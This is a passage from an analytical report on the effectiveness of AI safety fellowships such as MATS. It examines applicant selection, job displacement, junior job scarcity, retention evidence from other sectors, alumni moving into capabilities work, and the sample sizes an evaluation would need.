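The nearest thing to a career outcome is whether fellows later published. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application data distinguished moderately well between fellows who published and those who didn't, although the samples were small and the models were tested on the same data used to fit them. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publications. People who have published tend to publish again, so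 this score helps a programme find applicants like A, but it doesn't show who would have published without MATS.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* gives some advice that conflicts with its own figures. It claims that mentors almost never ranked applicants with low overall scores, and recommends a cutoff around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reached the mentors. But mentors ranked 19% of the bottom tenth and 30% of the third tenth. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have excluded about 32 of the 130 people in the sample whom mentors wanted.

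### First impressions of 60 junior researchers

Experienced researchers also misjudge newcomers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) reports figures from an anonymous senior safety researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 and who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher gave each person two scores out of ten, one for how promising the person had seemed at the first meeting and one for how promising they seemed at the time of scoring.

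Scores rose by only 0.05 points on average, so the first impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, nearly half the width of the 5-to-8 range where most scores fell. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the people's scores moved by more than that. Of the two people who now seemed most promising, the researcher had first thought one somewhat above average and the other below average.

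The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, knowing how people had turned out. Hindsight probably made the two scores more alike, so the true errors may have been larger. The impressions also came from a single meeting, and a full application with a work test should be more accurate.

Beth Barnes, who was then running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told LawrenceC that she had probably failed the standard coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp. She attended anyway and found that she was not much slower than people with a reputation for being good. One success story can't show how often rejected applicants would have done well. Barnes's remarks about hiring are more useful. She felt very uncertain about most candidates, even after extended work trials, because she wanted to know how fast they would improve, which is harder to judge than their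 current ability.

An admissions team can probably tell a capable applicant from one who isn't ready. It is much less likely to identify which of two capable applicants will have a career worth six times the other's, which it would need to do to justify choosing A on quality alone. According to the MATS analysis itself, fine ranking within the top fifth is largely guesswork. A fellowship could therefore set a firm standard for readiness and, among those who meet it, favour people with fewer other routes into the field, with little loss of measurable quality.

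### Should programmes recruit experienced professionals?

People who are well established in other careers rarely move into AI safety on their own, so a programme that brings one in has probably made a difference. The forum post *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues for recruiting them. The field needs managers, operations staff and communications specialists, and experienced people already know how to do those jobs. They also have track records, so recruiters can approach the best of them without waiting for applications. Fellowships suit them badly because few people will leave a good career for three months of low pay with no job promised afterwards.

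The post proposes a short workshop, then a grant for those who decide to move, then help finding a co-founder or an employer. Its model for the workshop is Praxis, whose organisers used competition results to pick out champion debaters and invited them to two days of talks on AI safety. The organisers are now helping interested participants with applications, but the post gives no results.

Such a workshop could have a very low success rate and still be good value. Suppose a weekend costs $2,000 per person and raises the chance of a move into AI safety from 1% to 4%, while a fellowship place costs $40,000. The cost of each added career would be:

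- $2,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $67,000 for the workshop
- $40,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ $133,000 for a fellowship that admits people like B
- $40,000 ÷ 0.05 = $800,000 for a fellowship that admits people like A

These costs are invented, and the workshop's cost excludes the grants that follow. Nobody has measured the three-point gain, which is the most important figure.

Experienced people who can lead research would be especially valuable. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors was holding organisations back. An experienced machine-learning manager might help ease that shortage after some retraining, but a communications director would not.

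Existing staff may also underrate people from unfamiliar careers. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly have to make decisions with too little information.

Readers of the proposal objected that although a weekend might be enough for an operations job, most people need much more help to understand how others in the field see the problem. They also objected that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt the wrong strategy. And they doubted that removing every obstacle is wise, since people who give up a salary to join have shown that they care about the work.

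The worry about commitment is reasonable, particularly for jobs in which someone must decide whether a system is safe enough to release. But a large pay cut also filters out people with children or a mortgage, as one objector conceded. The sectoral programmes tested motivation with compulsory interviews and information sessions, which demanded less of applicants. An AI safety programme could ask professionals to attend several evenings of reading and discussion before asking them to quit their jobs.

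## Are there jobs for the people being trained?

AI safety probably has too few junior research jobs for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026. Employers say that senior researchers, managers and operations staff are harder to find, though nobody has tested that claim well. When jobs are scarce, fellows may take posts that equally able people would have filled, and this displacement can cancel much of what a fellowship achieves. Even a study that selects fellows from the applicants by lottery can fail to detect it.

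### The French experiment

The best-known test began in France in 2007. The government paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had spent at least six months out of work or underemployed. A caseworker met each person about once a week, looked for suitable vacancies and followed up on their job search. The agency got its full fee only if the person found a job lasting at least six months and was still working six months later.

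*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that used two lotteries. The researchers sorted 235 local areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, the first lottery assigned each area a different share of eligible jobseekers to be offered the programme: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second lottery chose the individuals. The areas with no programme showed how jobseekers did when nobody nearby was getting this help.

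Eight months later, the economists looked at people who had been out of work at the start:

- People with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without one.
- People without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme.

Compared with living in an area with no programme, an offer therefore raised a person's chance of a stable job by only

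2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 percentage points

An ordinary trial compares people within the same area, so it would have measured the full 2.5. Most of that gap arose because people without an offer did worse than they would have if the programme had not existed.

Fewer than half of those offered a place took it up, so Crépon and colleagues also calculated the effect per 1,000 participants. Thirty-six participants had stable jobs because of the programme, but 48 of the about 2,300 other eligible jobseekers in the same areas missed out on one. The best estimate is therefore a net loss of 12 jobs, although the economists warn against treating this as a real loss, since the true figure could easily be zero. After a year, people with an offer were no more likely to have a stable job than those without one.

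The evidence for displacement is limited. The 2.1-point loss met only a lenient standard of statistical significance, and it came from men, which the economists could not explain. Losses also did not clearly grow as more people in an area got offers. That may be because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of work. Raising the share of eligible graduates with offers from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share among all these young job seekers by less than ten percentage points.

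But Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) ran another two-level lottery in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* and also found displacement. They add that the overall effect of job search assistance depends partly on how firms react.

In France, people without an offer lost most where jobs were scarce. J-PAL puts their loss in the most competitive markets at 7.7 points. Crépon and colleagues explain this with a model in which employers are short of something other than workers, such as managers or equipment, so they can't expand just because more people are searching hard. If employers can expand easily, they open more posts when candidates are better, and nobody loses out.

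The French agencies helped people search for work but did not teach them a trade. Training that makes people more productive could lead employers to create jobs, so it may displace fewer people.

### How 50 placements can add ten people

Suppose a fellowship draws lots among 200 qualified applicants and admits 100. The figures below are invented and show how many people in each group hold AI safety jobs two years later:

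| | If the fellowship did not exist | With the fellowship | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fellows | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| 100 people who lost the lottery | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Both groups | 60 | 70 | +10 |

Suppose 200 applicants to an AI safety fellowship are randomly split into two groups of 100, and only one group is admitted. Later, 50 of the fellows have jobs in the field, compared with 20 of the other applicants, so the trial finds an effect of 30 percentage points. But suppose the fellows took ten jobs that people in the other group would have held. Without the fellowship, 30 people in each group would have had jobs, or 60 in total. With it, 70 do, so the field has gained only ten people.

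If those ten jobs had belonged to people who never applied to the fellowship, the trial would have measured an effect of 50 − 30 = 20 points. That would be correct for the fellows, but the field would still have gained only ten people, and the trial's data would not show this.

The number of people working in a field can't exceed the number of jobs and grants that pay them. A fellowship therefore adds people to the field only if it fills jobs that would have stayed empty or creates new ones. It can also improve the field without enlarging it, if its fellows are better at the work than the people they displace.

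### How many junior jobs are there?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review by Weronika Żurek, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. This probably includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, because the field has only about 20 research fellowships, and each would have to train 100 to 125 people to reach that total.

Many of these people won't look for a job straight away, because they are still at university or going on to another fellowship. But if half of all the fellows do, and the field has 4,000 jobs, employers would have to hire 1,000 to 1,250 fellows in a single year to employ them all, which is 25% to 31% of the existing workforce. Some jobs would open up as people left, but fellows also compete with people who never did a fellowship.

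Job advertisements suggest that few AI safety jobs are for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) were clearly open to early-career applicants, while 46% had senior titles such as director or head of department. Anthropic's job board, analysed separately, had a similar share of early-career posts.

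The 6% is a minimum. A post counted as open to beginners only if its title contained a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if the advertisement asked for two years' experience or less. Nearly half of the posts did not indicate whether they were open to beginners, and some of those employers might well hire one.

A count on a single day also exaggerates the share of posts that are hard to fill. If an employer advertises one junior and one senior post every month, and takes one month to fill each junior post and six to fill each senior one, then on a typical day it has one junior and six senior posts open. Senior posts make up 86% of its open advertisements but only half of its hires. The snapshot is therefore better evidence that senior posts stay open for a long time than that junior posts don't exist.

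### Are senior staff really scarcer?

MATS Research interviewed 23 employers and funders, and their answers suggest that junior posts are lacking because new researchers need supervision. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, so even organisations with money to spend hire very selectively and look for people who can set their own direction from the start. The exceptions were some large organisations that could have supervised more people but had limits on headcount.

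This is close to the situation where Crépon and colleagues would expect displacement. When supervision is the limit, an extra junior researcher mostly competes with other juniors for the same places, while an extra supervisor creates more places. If one supervisor can manage four juniors, a programme that brings in ten supervisors could add as many as 50 people to the field (the ten supervisors and 40 juniors), provided that funders pay for the posts.

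Żurek's review covers the other kinds of staff:

| Type of work | What the review reports |
|---|---|
| Technical research | Plenty of able juniors; too few senior researchers and research managers |
| AI security | Nearly half of the AI company posts on one specialist job board asked for information security skills; very few programmes teach them |
| Policy | 15 to 20 fellowships; a need for political experience and for people with both technical and policy skills, but little public evidence |
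| Operations and building the field | Hundreds of applicants for a post, of whom almost none meet the employer's requirements |
| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, who hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| Founders and leaders | Anecdotes about shortages, but no systematic data |

The review and the interviews agree about senior researchers, but they are not independent. Żurek warns readers that she relies heavily on material from Ryan Kidd and others at MATS for everything except grantmaking, and that she had been in the field for four months when she published the review.

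The interviews record impressions. One person conducted and analysed them and wrote the report, which doesn't say how many of the 23 interviewees held each view. MATS also chose which organisations to approach, and it spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. MATS trains junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage of senior ones, which makes that finding more credible. It had more to gain from its conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring.

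Training numbers do not settle the question either. The organisers of a new residency for generalists (people who run programmes, manage staff or keep an organisation working) estimate that about seven fellowships will train some 300 people for non-research work in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. They also estimate that only a few hundred people do non-research work in the field, while a few thousand do research, so the two kinds of training may be about equally large relative to their workforces.

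Pay is more useful evidence, and it suggests the opposite. Employers who are short of a certain kind of worker usually offer more money. Żurek writes that technical posts tend to pay better than field-building, and that leading an organisation often pays no more than research. Perhaps AI safety organisations, most of which depend on donors, are slow to adjust their salaries. Or perhaps they want better managers, but not enough to pay more for them.

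A proper test would follow a large sample of vacancies and record how long each stayed open, how many applicants met the stated requirements and whether the employer raised the salary. Organisations' hiring records already contain most of this information.

### Experienced people who can't get in

Recent interviews with 18 experienced professionals suggest that they don't find it easy to get hired, despite the reported shortage of senior staff. They had spent 15 years on average in fields such as technology, law and government. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to move into AI safety.

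The interviewers also spoke to seven people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. Another hiring manager said each round produced at least 20 people who looked qualified to go further. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

Employers said they were cautious because some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and others could not talk about the experience they had listed. But several professionals thought their interviewers did not know how to judge their line of work. Both accounts could be true. An organisation run by researchers may struggle to tell a good head of operations from a bad one, and so conclude that no good candidates exist.

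Most of the 18 interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented. The interviews can show that capable-looking people fail to get into the field, but not how often.

The shortage also depends on what employers require. Many want operations staff who already know the field and share its aims, which rules out most experienced managers. Żurek wrote that hardly any groups outside AI safety and the effective altruism movement have experience building a field. Readers disagreed, and one pointed to the environmental movement, which has recruited and organised people for more than a century.

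Employers have a case for preferring insiders as managers. One hiring manager argued on a forum that researchers can learn to manage people adequately on the job, but managers without a technical background can't easily learn to judge which research matters. If so, some of today's junior fellows will become the managers the field lacks, but that will take years.

### Creating jobs and filling them faster

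Defenders of fellowships have two good replies to the worry about displacement. One is that alumni create jobs. Żurek cites a MATS figure that 10% of its earlier alumni have founded an AI safety organisation. Suppose that ten of 100 alumni work in pairs to found five organisations, and that each organisation employs six more people. That makes 40 posts. If two of the five would have existed without the fellowship, the other three account for

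3 × (2 + 6) = 24 new posts

Twenty-four is more than the ten people the fellowship in the earlier example added to the field. The true number could be far lower, because new organisations often compete with old ones for the same donors and senior staff. A new organisation that recruits an experienced researcher from another team may leave that team unable to take on juniors. Żurek found no solid data on how many AI safety organisations start each year or survive. She guesses that founders start a few dozen at most, and only a handful of these have much impact.

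The other reply is that fellowships make hiring cheaper and quicker. Employers told MATS that they trust direct experience of working with someone, or a reference from a researcher they know, more than interviews or even publications. A fellowship can supply both. Spending five minutes on each of those 670 applications would take about 56 hours, so a trusted shortlist can save a small organisation a lot of time.

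Faster hiring also adds research time. If references from mentors let employers fill 40 posts three months sooner, the field gains

40 × 0.25 = 10 years of work

even if the same number of people end up with jobs. And if an employer would otherwise have left the post empty for fear of a bad hire, the fellow displaces nobody.

But when a reference only moves a fellow ahead of someone equally good, the employer saves time and the other candidate is worse off. Some employers also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

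### Do new safety duties mean new posts?

Political commitments could create jobs from outside the existing field. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

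It is too early to count the posts, but there are reasons to expect recent fellows to get few of them. A company can form a safety team by moving people it already employs. According to the MATS interviews, AI companies rely heavily on internal hiring for people to build safety measures into their products, because the work requires years of software engineering experience and knowledge of the company's systems.

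Much of the auditing may go to established firms. Desai (2026), who writes about the auditors in *Schellman CEO*, heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that already sells accredited AI assurance. Such firms have their own staff and training, though they may want people who can test a model for dangerous abilities.

Some safety hiring was under way before the companies signed the accord in September. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised several posts on the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of highly capable AI. Later estimates of the accord's effect should not include jobs like these.

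The six companies and their auditors would need to hire 200 to 250 people, or roughly 33 to 42 per company, to employ just a tenth of those finishing fellowships in 2026.

### Will AI do the junior work?

When MATS interviewed employers in late 2025, most still wanted "iterators", its term for people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. But they expected AI to reduce the need for juniors in this kind of technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also thought that people who can open up a new line of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experiments.

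Some teams at leading AI companies said AI had "completely changed" how they worked in three years. They were moving towards AI agents that can build a whole software feature on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors because they could spot and correct the AI's bad designs. Juniors often accepted the output unchanged, and someone had to rewrite it later.

These accounts are mostly about software engineering, but they matter for junior safety research because much of that work is writing code and running experiments. None of them measures how much junior work AI has replaced. MATS acknowledged that it had not formally checked whether the predictions in its previous report, from 2024, were accurate. But AI systems have become much better at long technical tasks since the interviews, so the estimate of two to five years may be too long.

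The job advertisements from June 2026 fit these expectations, but they can't show that AI is the cause. There is no earlier count to compare them with, and a shortage of supervisors would produce the same lack of junior posts.

AI agents could also ease that shortage by taking over senior researchers' routine work, which would give them more time to supervise people. But senior researchers might supervise agents instead, because an agent costs less than a junior colleague and doesn't need months of training.

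Each employer might sensibly choose not to hire juniors, even though the field would suffer. Senior researchers usually learned their judgement by working under someone else, so a field that stops hiring juniors will have fewer senior people later. An organisation that spends two years teaching a junior researcher to work independently may also lose that person to a rival. Katz and colleagues think this risk discourages training in other industries.

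## What keeps people in a field after they are hired?

Coaching and cash bonuses after hiring have a mixed record. Most American programmes of this kind had no effect, and in Britain the gains for lone parents faded after the programme ended. Health workers who take money to serve in short-staffed areas often keep working in such areas, but they may have wanted to anyway. A further difficulty is that people in AI safety disagree about which jobs count as staying in the field.

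### Three meanings of staying

"Staying" can mean that a trainee still earns more than she would have without the programme, still works in the industry she trained for, or still works on the same mission. Suppose a charity trains a nurse to work in poor rural areas, and five years later she works at a cosmetic clinic in a city. She has kept her higher pay and is still in health care, but she has left the mission. An AI safety researcher who moves to a team that makes models more powerful has done much the same.

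Training trials mostly measure earnings, because tax and wage records let researchers follow people cheaply for years. Some also record participants' industry, usually only once. The sectoral trials did not measure commitment to a mission, because they were designed to get people better jobs. Studies of research grants come closer to measuring it, because they track whether scientists keep applying for funding.

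Retention is also easy to measure badly, even in a trial. Suppose a coaching programme gets 60 of 100 people into work, and 44 of them still have jobs a year later. In the control group, 50 of 100 find work and 40 still have jobs. The retention rates among people who found work are

44 ÷ 60 = 73% with coaching, and 40 ÷ 50 = 80% without it

Coaching left four more people in work, although it appears to have made retention worse. Retention looks worse because coaching helped ten people into jobs they would not otherwise have found, and those people were less likely to stay. A fair comparison includes everyone in the lottery, and on that basis 44% of those offered coaching were still in work, compared with 40% of those who were not.

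### Coaching and bonuses after hiring

The US government launched the Employment Retention and Advancement (ERA) project in 1999 because many people who left welfare for work soon lost their jobs. The project tested 16 programmes by lottery (ACF 2012). MDRC's *How Effective Are Different Approaches Aiming to Increase Employment Retention and Advancement?* gives the final results for 12 of them. Three, in Texas, Chicago and California, raised annual earnings by 7% to 15% and helped people keep their jobs, but the other nine did neither.

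MDRC suggests that most of the programmes gave people little more help than the control group was already getting. Staff also spent so much time finding new jobs for people who had lost theirs that they had little time left for those still in work. REDF Workshop, a resource for organisations that employ disadvantaged people, adds that much of the coaching was generic, so people stopped using it.

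A larger British trial gave people much more help. *Breaking the low pay, no pay cycle* (Hendra, Riccio and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 16,000 people for five years. Half of them, chosen by lottery, got up to 33 months with an adviser, who helped them find a job and then coached them in it. They could also earn £400 for each 17-week period in which they worked at least 30 hours a week for 13 weeks, up to six times. The programme also paid for training and gave a bonus for finishing a course.

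| Group | People | Earnings effect, 2005–06 | Earnings effect, 2008–09 | Effect on having any work in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed lone parents | 6,787 | +£308 (9%) | −£35, not significant | −1.0 point, not significant |
| Lone parents in part-time work | 2,815 | +£402 (6%) | +£234, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |
| Long-term unemployed, aged 25 or over | 6,782 | +£312 (11%) | +£363 (10%) | +1.9 points |

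The lone parents earned more at first because more of them worked full-time, which the bonus required. Among those who had started in part-time work, the programme raised the share working full-time by nearly 13 percentage points after two years. By the fifth year the gap had narrowed to seven points as the control group caught up.

Lack of contact can't explain why the gains faded. Among unemployed lone parents who found work, 61% of those in the programme got help or advice while in the job, compared with 19% of the control group. In earlier American and Canadian trials of cash incentives, the effects also faded around the time the payments stopped.

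The long-term unemployed did better, and the government got back about £4 for every £1 it spent on them. But although the programme was designed to improve retention, a further analysis that Hendra and colleagues cite found that most of the effect on employment came from more people starting work, and less from people keeping their jobs for longer.

The lottery assigned the coaching and the bonuses as one package, so their effects can't be separated. Among unemployed lone parents, the effects were larger at job centres that emphasised support in work and where more people knew about the bonus, and the effects on employment were smaller at centres that emphasised training. These comparisons offer a hint, but the centres may have differed in other ways too.

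These trials can't predict what would keep a machine-learning researcher in AI safety, because most of the participants were poor and many had problems with childcare, transport or health. But they are a reason not to assume that people will keep doing something after a programme stops paying them to do it.

### Scholarships that require service

Health systems have tried a stricter approach, paying students or qualified health workers, usually doctors, who agree to work for some years in an area short of medical staff. *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such programmes, 34 of them American. Participants received between about $1,400 and $28,500 per year of service, in 2000 prices.

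Across 25 programmes, an average of 71% of participants who were available to serve had served or were serving. Most programmes let people buy their way out, some by repaying the money and others by paying up to three times the loan plus interest. Programmes with no buyout option had a higher completion rate (84% compared with 67%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The timing of the commitment may matter more. In American state programmes, people who signed up after training were more likely to serve than those who signed up as students. Bärnighausen and Bloom point out that students' preferences change. For example, someone who planned to be a family doctor may become interested in a specialty that needs a large hospital.

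The results after the obligation ended depend on what counts as staying:

- Six of seven studies found that participants were less likely than other health workers to stay in the area where they had started. The seventh found no significant difference.
- Eleven of 13 studies found that participants were more likely to work in some underserved area. The other two found the opposite.

Both can be true, because a doctor may leave one poor district for another. Participants often had little choice about where they served, so it is unsurprising that many left their original placements. A researcher could likewise leave an AI safety organisation but stay in the field.

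It is much less certain that the money caused people to stay in this kind of work. All 43 studies were observational, and the people who most wanted to work in poor areas may have been the most likely to sign up. Two studies accounted for students' earlier interest in such work and still found that participants were more likely to be doing it later. This strengthens the case that the money had an effect, but among students who reported a strong interest, those who signed a contract may still have been more committed than those who didn't.

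The comparisons also left out people who took the money and never served. Suppose that 100 people sign contracts, 71 serve, and 40 of those are still working in underserved areas ten years later. If none of the other 29 are, the retention rate is

40 ÷ 71 = 56% of those who served, but 40 ÷ 100 = 40% of those who signed

If 45% of similar doctors without a contract work in such areas, the programme appears to raise that share by 11 percentage points using the first figure and lower it by five using the second. All of these numbers except the 71% are invented.

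An AI safety funder could copy this model by paying for a doctorate in return for three years of safety work. The contract would have to define safety work, which is harder than defining the underserved areas that a health service can mark on a map.

### After a MATS extension

AI safety programmes mostly try to keep people by funding them for longer. MATS now offers its stronger fellows another 6 to 12 months, up from four months in 2024. That year, 36 of the 50 fellows who applied got an extension, after an endorsement from their mentor and a review of their research plan. They spent the time finishing projects, with regular help from a research manager, and about three-quarters published their results in some form.

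Five months after the extension ended, MATS had information on 18 of the 36:

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Working full-time on AI safety | 11 (61%) |
| Doing some safety-related work | 4 (22%) |
| Without a job or funding | 3 (17%) |

The true rate was between 31% (11 of 36), if none of the 18 others were working full-time on safety, and 81%, if all of them were. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, so the result also depends on whether that counts as a job. MATS had no comparison group. It had chosen these fellows partly for their promise, so comparing them with fellows who got no extension would have overstated the programme's effect.

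Most of the fellows wanted to join a leading AI company or an established safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do safety work at a leading company and got such a job, although one person took a technical job outside safety at one of these companies. It called the three unemployed alumni a partial failure of its own support, and partly blamed the shortage of posts. Some people who leave AI safety may therefore still be just as interested in the mission.

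A longer extension also delays finding out whether fellows stay in the field once their funding ends. A fellow who does 12 weeks and then a funded year is still in the programme 14 months after starting, so an evaluator who checks after a year will count that person as retained. Results for British lone parents similarly looked successful while the bonuses lasted.

### How many alumni move into capabilities work?

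The exit that worries people most is a move into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Ryan Kidd of MATS has written that the programme's long-term career data show alumni in safety and capabilities jobs at a ratio of about eight to one. Other figures in the field imply higher ratios:

| | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|
| MATS's 2024 alumni survey | 56 to 1 |
| The same survey with two late replies | About 19 to 1 |
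| Clay's estimate for nine fellowships | About 18 to 1 |
| Kidd, MATS alumni | About 8 to 1 |

MATS now reports that 75% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If that is right, Kidd's ratio of eight to one would put about 9% in capabilities work (75 ÷ 8). This estimate is rough because Kidd did not publish the counts or definitions behind his ratio. Clay counted anyone at a leading AI company outside its safety teams, which would include lawyers.

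The gap between 56 to 1 and 8 to 1 does not necessarily mean that more alumni are leaving. The survey may have missed some people who had moved to capabilities, and it asked respondents to classify themselves. Of the three who eventually chose capabilities, one described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The count could be one, two or three, depending on how strictly capabilities work is defined. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, also covers how blurred the line between safety and capabilities work has become.

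These figures don't include salaries, so they can't show whether better pay drew people away. They also don't show how MATS affected alumni's careers. If 9% of alumni do capabilities work but 15% would have done so without the programme, then the programme kept some alumni out of that work.

Kidd thinks the ratio is easily good enough. He estimates that one new safety researcher of average ability makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he considers ten plausible. The argument rests on how few safety researchers there are. In an example from another forum user, the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 of each. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress even though half the trainees went into capabilities.

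That conclusion holds only if the ratio is what matters. The programme in the example also made the capabilities workforce 5% larger, which could outweigh the benefit if the danger depends on how soon very powerful systems arrive. Another user objected that some safety research may do harm by making today's models reliable enough to sell without making far more capable ones safe. If so, some of the eight should be counted on the capabilities side of the ratio.

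### Does a safety job at a frontier company count?

The same objection is central to a dispute about frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. Many alumni want to join these companies' safety teams, and programmes count those jobs as successes.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that some roles at these companies may be among the best for reducing risk, because much of the important safety, governance and security work happens there. When 80,000 Hours revised the guide in 2024, it had become more worried about the companies, and its overall view was "it's complicated". Joe Carlsmith acted on a similar judgement in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains his move from one of the field's main funders to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

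Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues more broadly that safety-minded people should take part in frontier development. He thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if a more careful rival dropped out. A company at the frontier can also work out cheap safety measures that others might adopt.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies. He was leaving capabilities work, so a count of people leaving safety jobs should not include him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic had publicly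 endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety teams are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. If that is common, long service on a safety team may be a sign of resignation to the race as much as of influence.

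Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design, and says it lacks people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Karnofsky and Carlsmith work at Anthropic, so they have a stake in the opposite answer.

The disagreement is largely about what one more person on a safety team changes. The forum post *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* argues that an extra researcher would hardly improve the odds, and might be legally unable to take an important discovery outside the company. Anthropic's fellowship is heavily oversubscribed, so the company could probably fill a junior safety post quickly, and the departure would do little harm to its safety work. A senior researcher would be harder to replace, but outside organisations also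 need senior researchers most.

Working outside AI companies also has limits. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he doubts that governments will restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He wants to show that independent checks can work, but these checks need information from the companies, so his plan depends partly on people inside them being willing to share it.

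### One list of alumni, five retention rates

Suppose a fellowship looks up 100 alumni three years after they finish and finds them in the following jobs. The figures are invented.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI safety at a frontier company | 30 |
| AI safety at a nonprofit, university or government | 25 |
| Independent AI safety research | 15 |
| Capabilities work | 10 |
| Something else, or no job | 20 |

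Its retention rate could be any of these:

- 80% work in AI
- 70% work on AI safety
- 55% have an AI safety job with an employer
- 40% work on AI safety outside the frontier companies
- 25% have an AI safety job with an employer outside the frontier companies

The choice of which safety work to count can change which programme looks better. If a second fellowship has 100 alumni, it might have five on safety teams at frontier companies, 45 in safety jobs elsewhere and five doing independent research. Counting all of this work gives it a rate of 55%, compared with 70% for the first fellowship. But a funder who agrees with Bengio would exclude the jobs at frontier companies, which puts the second fellowship ahead by 50% to 40%.

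Suppose ten of the first fellowship's alumni take Bengio's advice. If they all find safety jobs elsewhere, the 70% stays the same and the 40% rises to 50%. If none of them does, the 70% falls to 60% and the 40% stays the same. The date of the survey also matters. Benton explained his decision in September, two weeks after leaving Anthropic and before starting at METR, so a survey that week might have recorded him as having no job in AI safety.

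## How could AI safety programmes measure their effect?

An AI safety fellowship could roughly estimate its effect within weeks by finding out what became of the applicants it nearly admitted. A precise estimate requires more people than most fellowships admit in a year, so fellowships would have to combine several rounds or work together. Laura Thomas-Walters proposed a joint study in her audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. Ryan Kidd of MATS and other commenters raised objections that any evaluator would have to address.

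### How many people does a study need?

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. With two groups of equal size, the number of people in each group has to be about

7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

where a is the share who would hold AI safety jobs without the fellowship and b is the share who hold them with it. (The 7.85 comes from the 80% and the 5%.) To detect a rise from 60% to 75%, a study needs

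7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 150 people per group

and to detect a rise from 60% to 70%, it needs

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 350 people per group

Few fellowships come close to these numbers in one round:

| Fellows per round | Smallest rise from 60% that one round could reliably detect | Rounds to detect a rise to 75% | Rounds to detect a rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (a small LASR Labs cohort) | None | 13 | 30 |
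| 30 (ARENA) | 30 points | 5 | 12 |
| 120 (MATS) | 17 points | 2 | 3 |

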